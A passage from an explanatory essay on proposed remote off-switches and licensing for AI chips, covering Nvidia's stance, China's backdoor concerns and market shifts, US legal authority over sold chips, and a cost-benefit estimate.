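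Nvidia has also changed its position on monitoring. In 2025 it defended monitoring software that customers use with their knowledge and consent, but in November 2026 it made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign neoclouds. It has still kept its promise about kill switches.

Rohlf makes a different objection, comparing these mechanisms to digital rights management (DRM), the technology meant to stop people from copying films and games. DRM has to give the customer both the locked film and the equipment that unlocks it. A restricted AI chip likewise gives both the computing power and the lock to the person who wants to break the lock. Rohlf concludes that the system would have to be nearly perfect to have long-term value, since one general software flaw could unlock every chip.

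The comparison with DRM is fair for software flaws but too pessimistic for physical attacks. Someone who breaks a film's protection can give copies to the whole world, but someone who opens a chip in a laboratory unlocks only that chip, because computing power can't be copied. DRM can also be commercially useful even if it only delays copying for the first few weeks of sales. A restriction on AI chips might similarly be worthwhile if it delayed a rival by a year or two, though not if the aim was to prevent a catastrophe permanently.

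Supporters of flexHEGs had addressed the problem of trust before Nvidia's statement. In April 2025, Aarne and Petrie argued that commercial security features often aren't good enough, because chipmakers hurry to release products and buyers can't easily judge how secure they are. They favor a patient, open process with expert review, which could build on existing open-source projects such as OpenTitan, a security chip design.

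A published design can still contain hidden weaknesses. Aarne and Petrie mention the suspicion that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened a public encryption standard called Dual_EC_DRBG. They therefore suggest that the participating countries develop parts of the system together and justify each choice to one another, which should make it harder to disguise a deliberate weakness as an ordinary design decision.

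If two countries don't trust each other enough for this, each could supply one of the duplicate processors that guard against a dishonest manufacturer, and the chip would lock down if the processors' outputs didn't match. Both countries would still have to trust whatever compared the outputs and the enclosure around it, so Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting one country's enclosure inside the other's. They admit that duplication would raise costs, for example from 5 percent of the chip's cost to 10 percent.

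Open review and duplicate processors help protect against hidden functions, but not against an authorized signer who uses a documented function to punish a political opponent. That protection has to come from divided keys, the baseline rules and the courts.

### China's objections and the move to other suppliers

On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain the "backdoor security risks" of its H20 chip. In a statement quoted in TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025), the regulator noted that US lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and claimed that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips already had mature tracking and remote shutdown technology. It cited three Chinese laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, and asked Nvidia for supporting documents.

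Nvidia issued a denial days later and, according to Jiahui Huang's *Nvidia Reiterates Its Chips Don’t Have Back Doors*, also published it in Chinese on WeChat. The regulator's statement offered no technical evidence, and the China technology analyst Paul Triolo, quoted by a commenter on Schneier's post, was skeptical for that reason. But the regulator's worry was reasonable even without proof of an existing backdoor, because members of Congress were proposing to require location checks and Washington think tanks had published designs for licenses that a US agency could refuse to renew.

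Since then Nvidia has lost much of the Chinese market. Its chief executive says it once had about 95 percent, according to Los Angeles Times' *Nvidia’s AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026) gives figures from the research firm IDC for the first half of 2026:

| | AI accelerators shipped in China | Change from a year earlier | Share |
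|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 678,000 | Down 44% | 34% |
| Huawei | 572,000 | Up from just over 300,000 | 28% |
| All suppliers | 2,008,000 | Not given | 100% |

The investment research firm Bernstein had also forecast a fall, but a much steeper one, to about 8 percent for 2026 as a whole. The two firms can't be counting the same thing, because if Nvidia's 678,000 chips were only 8 percent of a year's shipments, China would have to take delivery of about 8.5 million accelerators in 2026, more than four times IDC's figure for the first half.

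It is much harder to show that fear of remote control caused the decline. The Standard attributes the decline to US export controls and to Beijing's promotion of domestic chips and its approval requirement for Nvidia imports. In January 2026 China restricted purchases of the H200 to special cases such as university research. BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026) reports that observers disagreed about whether the motive was security, industrial policy or trade bargaining.

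Chinese companies don't seem very frightened. They had ordered more than $54 billion worth of H200s for 2026, according to BGR. In early November, about 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland in bulk, according to Exame's *A Nvidia perde terreno na China. Até onde as chinesas podem avançar?* (2026). That is nearly as many as Nvidia shipped to China in the first half of the year. An analyst quoted in The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026) says Chinese developers still train their models on cutting-edge Nvidia chips.

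In practice, many of them also accept computing that someone else can switch off. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that rented computing abroad provides 24 percent of China's AI computing resources and smuggled Nvidia chips another 22 percent. A foreign operator can close a rented account within minutes, so the companies that rent would evidently rather risk losing access than have too little computing power.

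That preference may change now that the United States has used its power over rentals. After the November 2026 rule took effect, the developer Moonshot AI reportedly abandoned a $150 million deal for data-center capacity in Indonesia. Reuters reported that Zhipu AI might have to delay its next model until 2027. Such setbacks give Chinese companies a commercial reason, in addition to their government's political one, to want chips that no American can affect.

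Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, argue that each added layer of monitoring or conditions can shorten how long US companies keep their influence over China's AI industry. They also cite reports that Beijing sometimes approved foreign chips only if the buyer also bought domestic ones, in a ratio of 70 to 30. This suggests that China would be reducing its dependence on Nvidia even without hardware controls. An off-switch would probably speed up this shift and make it easier to justify, but the available evidence doesn't show by how much.

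### Authority over chips already sold

The US government's authority is clearest when chips are exported. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* argues that the Bureau of Industry and Security could use its existing powers to set conditions for when restrictions apply, and to treat technologies that are easy to smuggle or misuse more strictly. A manufacturer could then choose between adding security features and facing tighter controls. The buyer would know about the restriction before paying, which would avoid most property disputes.

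The case is different for a chip that already has an owner and is staying where it is. The government might order the manufacturer to write and sign a restrictive update, order the owner to install it, or both. In the nearest American precedent, the FBI obtained a court order in 2016 that would have made Apple write special software to help it get into an iPhone used by an attacker in San Bernardino, California. Apple fought the order. Bernabei and colleagues recount that the FBI then hired someone else to break into the phone, so the courts never settled whether the government could compel that kind of help. An order to Nvidia would be broader, since it would affect thousands of customers whom nobody suspected of a crime. A specific law from Congress would put the government in a much stronger position.

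American owners could claim compensation. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use, and in 2015 the Supreme Court confirmed that this protection covers movable goods as well as land. But courts usually give the government more freedom to regulate how people use their property than to seize it. An order that permanently disabled 10,000 chips, at $25,000 each, would look much like taking $250 million of equipment. A ban on using the same chips for training runs above 10²⁶ operations would look more like ordinary regulation, especially if the owner had never planned such a run.

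Owners could also sue the manufacturer for breaking its promises. In 2010 Sony released an update for its PlayStation 3 console that removed the ability to run other operating systems, such as Linux. Owners could refuse the update, but then they lost access to Sony's online network. Some sued, and Sony settled. A chipmaker that acted under a legal order would have a better defense than Sony did, at least in American courts. Customers elsewhere could sue in their own countries' courts, where a US order might carry little weight, and their governments could forbid them to install the chipmaker's update.

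If an owner broke the restriction, the manufacturer might sue under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which prohibits bypassing technical locks that control access to copyrighted works. Firmware is a copyrighted work, but it is less certain that the act would cover a license check on a chip. In 2004 a federal appeals court ruled against the printer company Lexmark, which had sued under the act to stop a company from making parts that let rival toner cartridges work in its printers. The court reasoned in part that anyone who bought a printer could already read its software, so the lock controlled use of the machine, not access to the work. An owner who unlocked an AI chip could make the same argument, though it would be less convincing if the manufacturer had encrypted the firmware.

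The act also lets the Librarian of Congress grant exemptions every three years, some of which let owners bypass locks to repair their devices. State repair laws mostly concern consumer products and farm machinery, so they would not cover many data-center chips. Still, a tamper-responding enclosure would conflict with the purpose of these laws, because an owner who opened it to replace a failed part could destroy the chip. Congress could resolve the conflict by exempting these chips from repair laws or by requiring the manufacturer to provide prompt repairs at a fair price.

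The information a chip reports raises a separate problem. Bernabei and colleagues ask who would receive it, how the recipients would protect it, and whether it would reveal trade secrets. They suggest collecting only what is needed to check a developer's claims, such as whether a training run had passed a threshold. They also mention snapshots of the model, which many companies would regard as their most sensitive information.

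An international body could answer some objections to American control, but setting one up might take too long. Bernabei and colleagues report that seven years passed between the first US proposals for international control of nuclear material and President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech. Countries then took three more years to negotiate the founding statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency and another year to bring it into force. A chip sold at the start of a similar process would be obsolete long before it ended.

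### When an off-switch would be proportionate

Supporters usually compare hardware controls with export bans, not with an unrestricted market. CNAS points out that today's controls apply to everyone in a restricted country, whatever they plan to do with the chips, because officials can't tell who has a chip after export. It also expects the controls to become more burdensome, because as chips and training methods improve, a given dangerous ability will take less hardware and the government will have to restrict more products. A license that could distinguish a medical laboratory from a military contractor might let the laboratory buy chips that a ban would deny it.

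Sastry and colleagues write that remote enforcement "may only be warranted if the expected harm from AI is extremely high", and would reserve it for cases where fast action is particularly valuable. They also want regular reviews of which technologies the rules cover, and legal safeguards against misuse. Aarne and Petrie think governments will adopt something like flexHEGs only if they come to see AI as about as dangerous as nuclear technology. They argue that governments would then impose some kind of oversight anyway, and that flexHEGs could make it more private and less dependent on a single country.

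NVIDIA rejects kill switches under any circumstances. Rohlf questions the engineering, and in April 2024 he was also skeptical that models become more dangerous as they get larger, which he said people mostly assumed without data. If he is right, a limit on training computation would burden every large developer and prevent little harm.

Whether licensing is worth the risk of failures depends heavily on the size of the danger, as a rough calculation shows. At $2 an hour each, the 52 million H100-equivalents projected for the end of 2026 would provide about $900 billion worth of use a year. If license failures stopped chips 0.1 percent of the time, the lost use would cost about $900 million a year. Licensing would make up for that loss if it lowered the yearly chance of a $10 trillion disaster by about 1 in 11,000. People who share Rohlf's doubts would not find this worthwhile, though people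 who take such disasters seriously would.

The calculation leaves out abuse of the controls, which is harder to quantify and probably the more serious objection. The calculation also counts only the risk that the system removes. If hostile owners can break the license or buy chips without one, honest owners will bear nearly all the burden for very little benefit.

The case for an off-switch is therefore strongest for a new chip going to a buyer who otherwise couldn't have it, since that buyer can refuse the terms and be no worse off than under a ban. The case is weakest for a hospital or university that already owns an unrestricted chip and poses no particular danger, because it would take on the risk of an outage or a politically motivated shutdown and get nothing in return.
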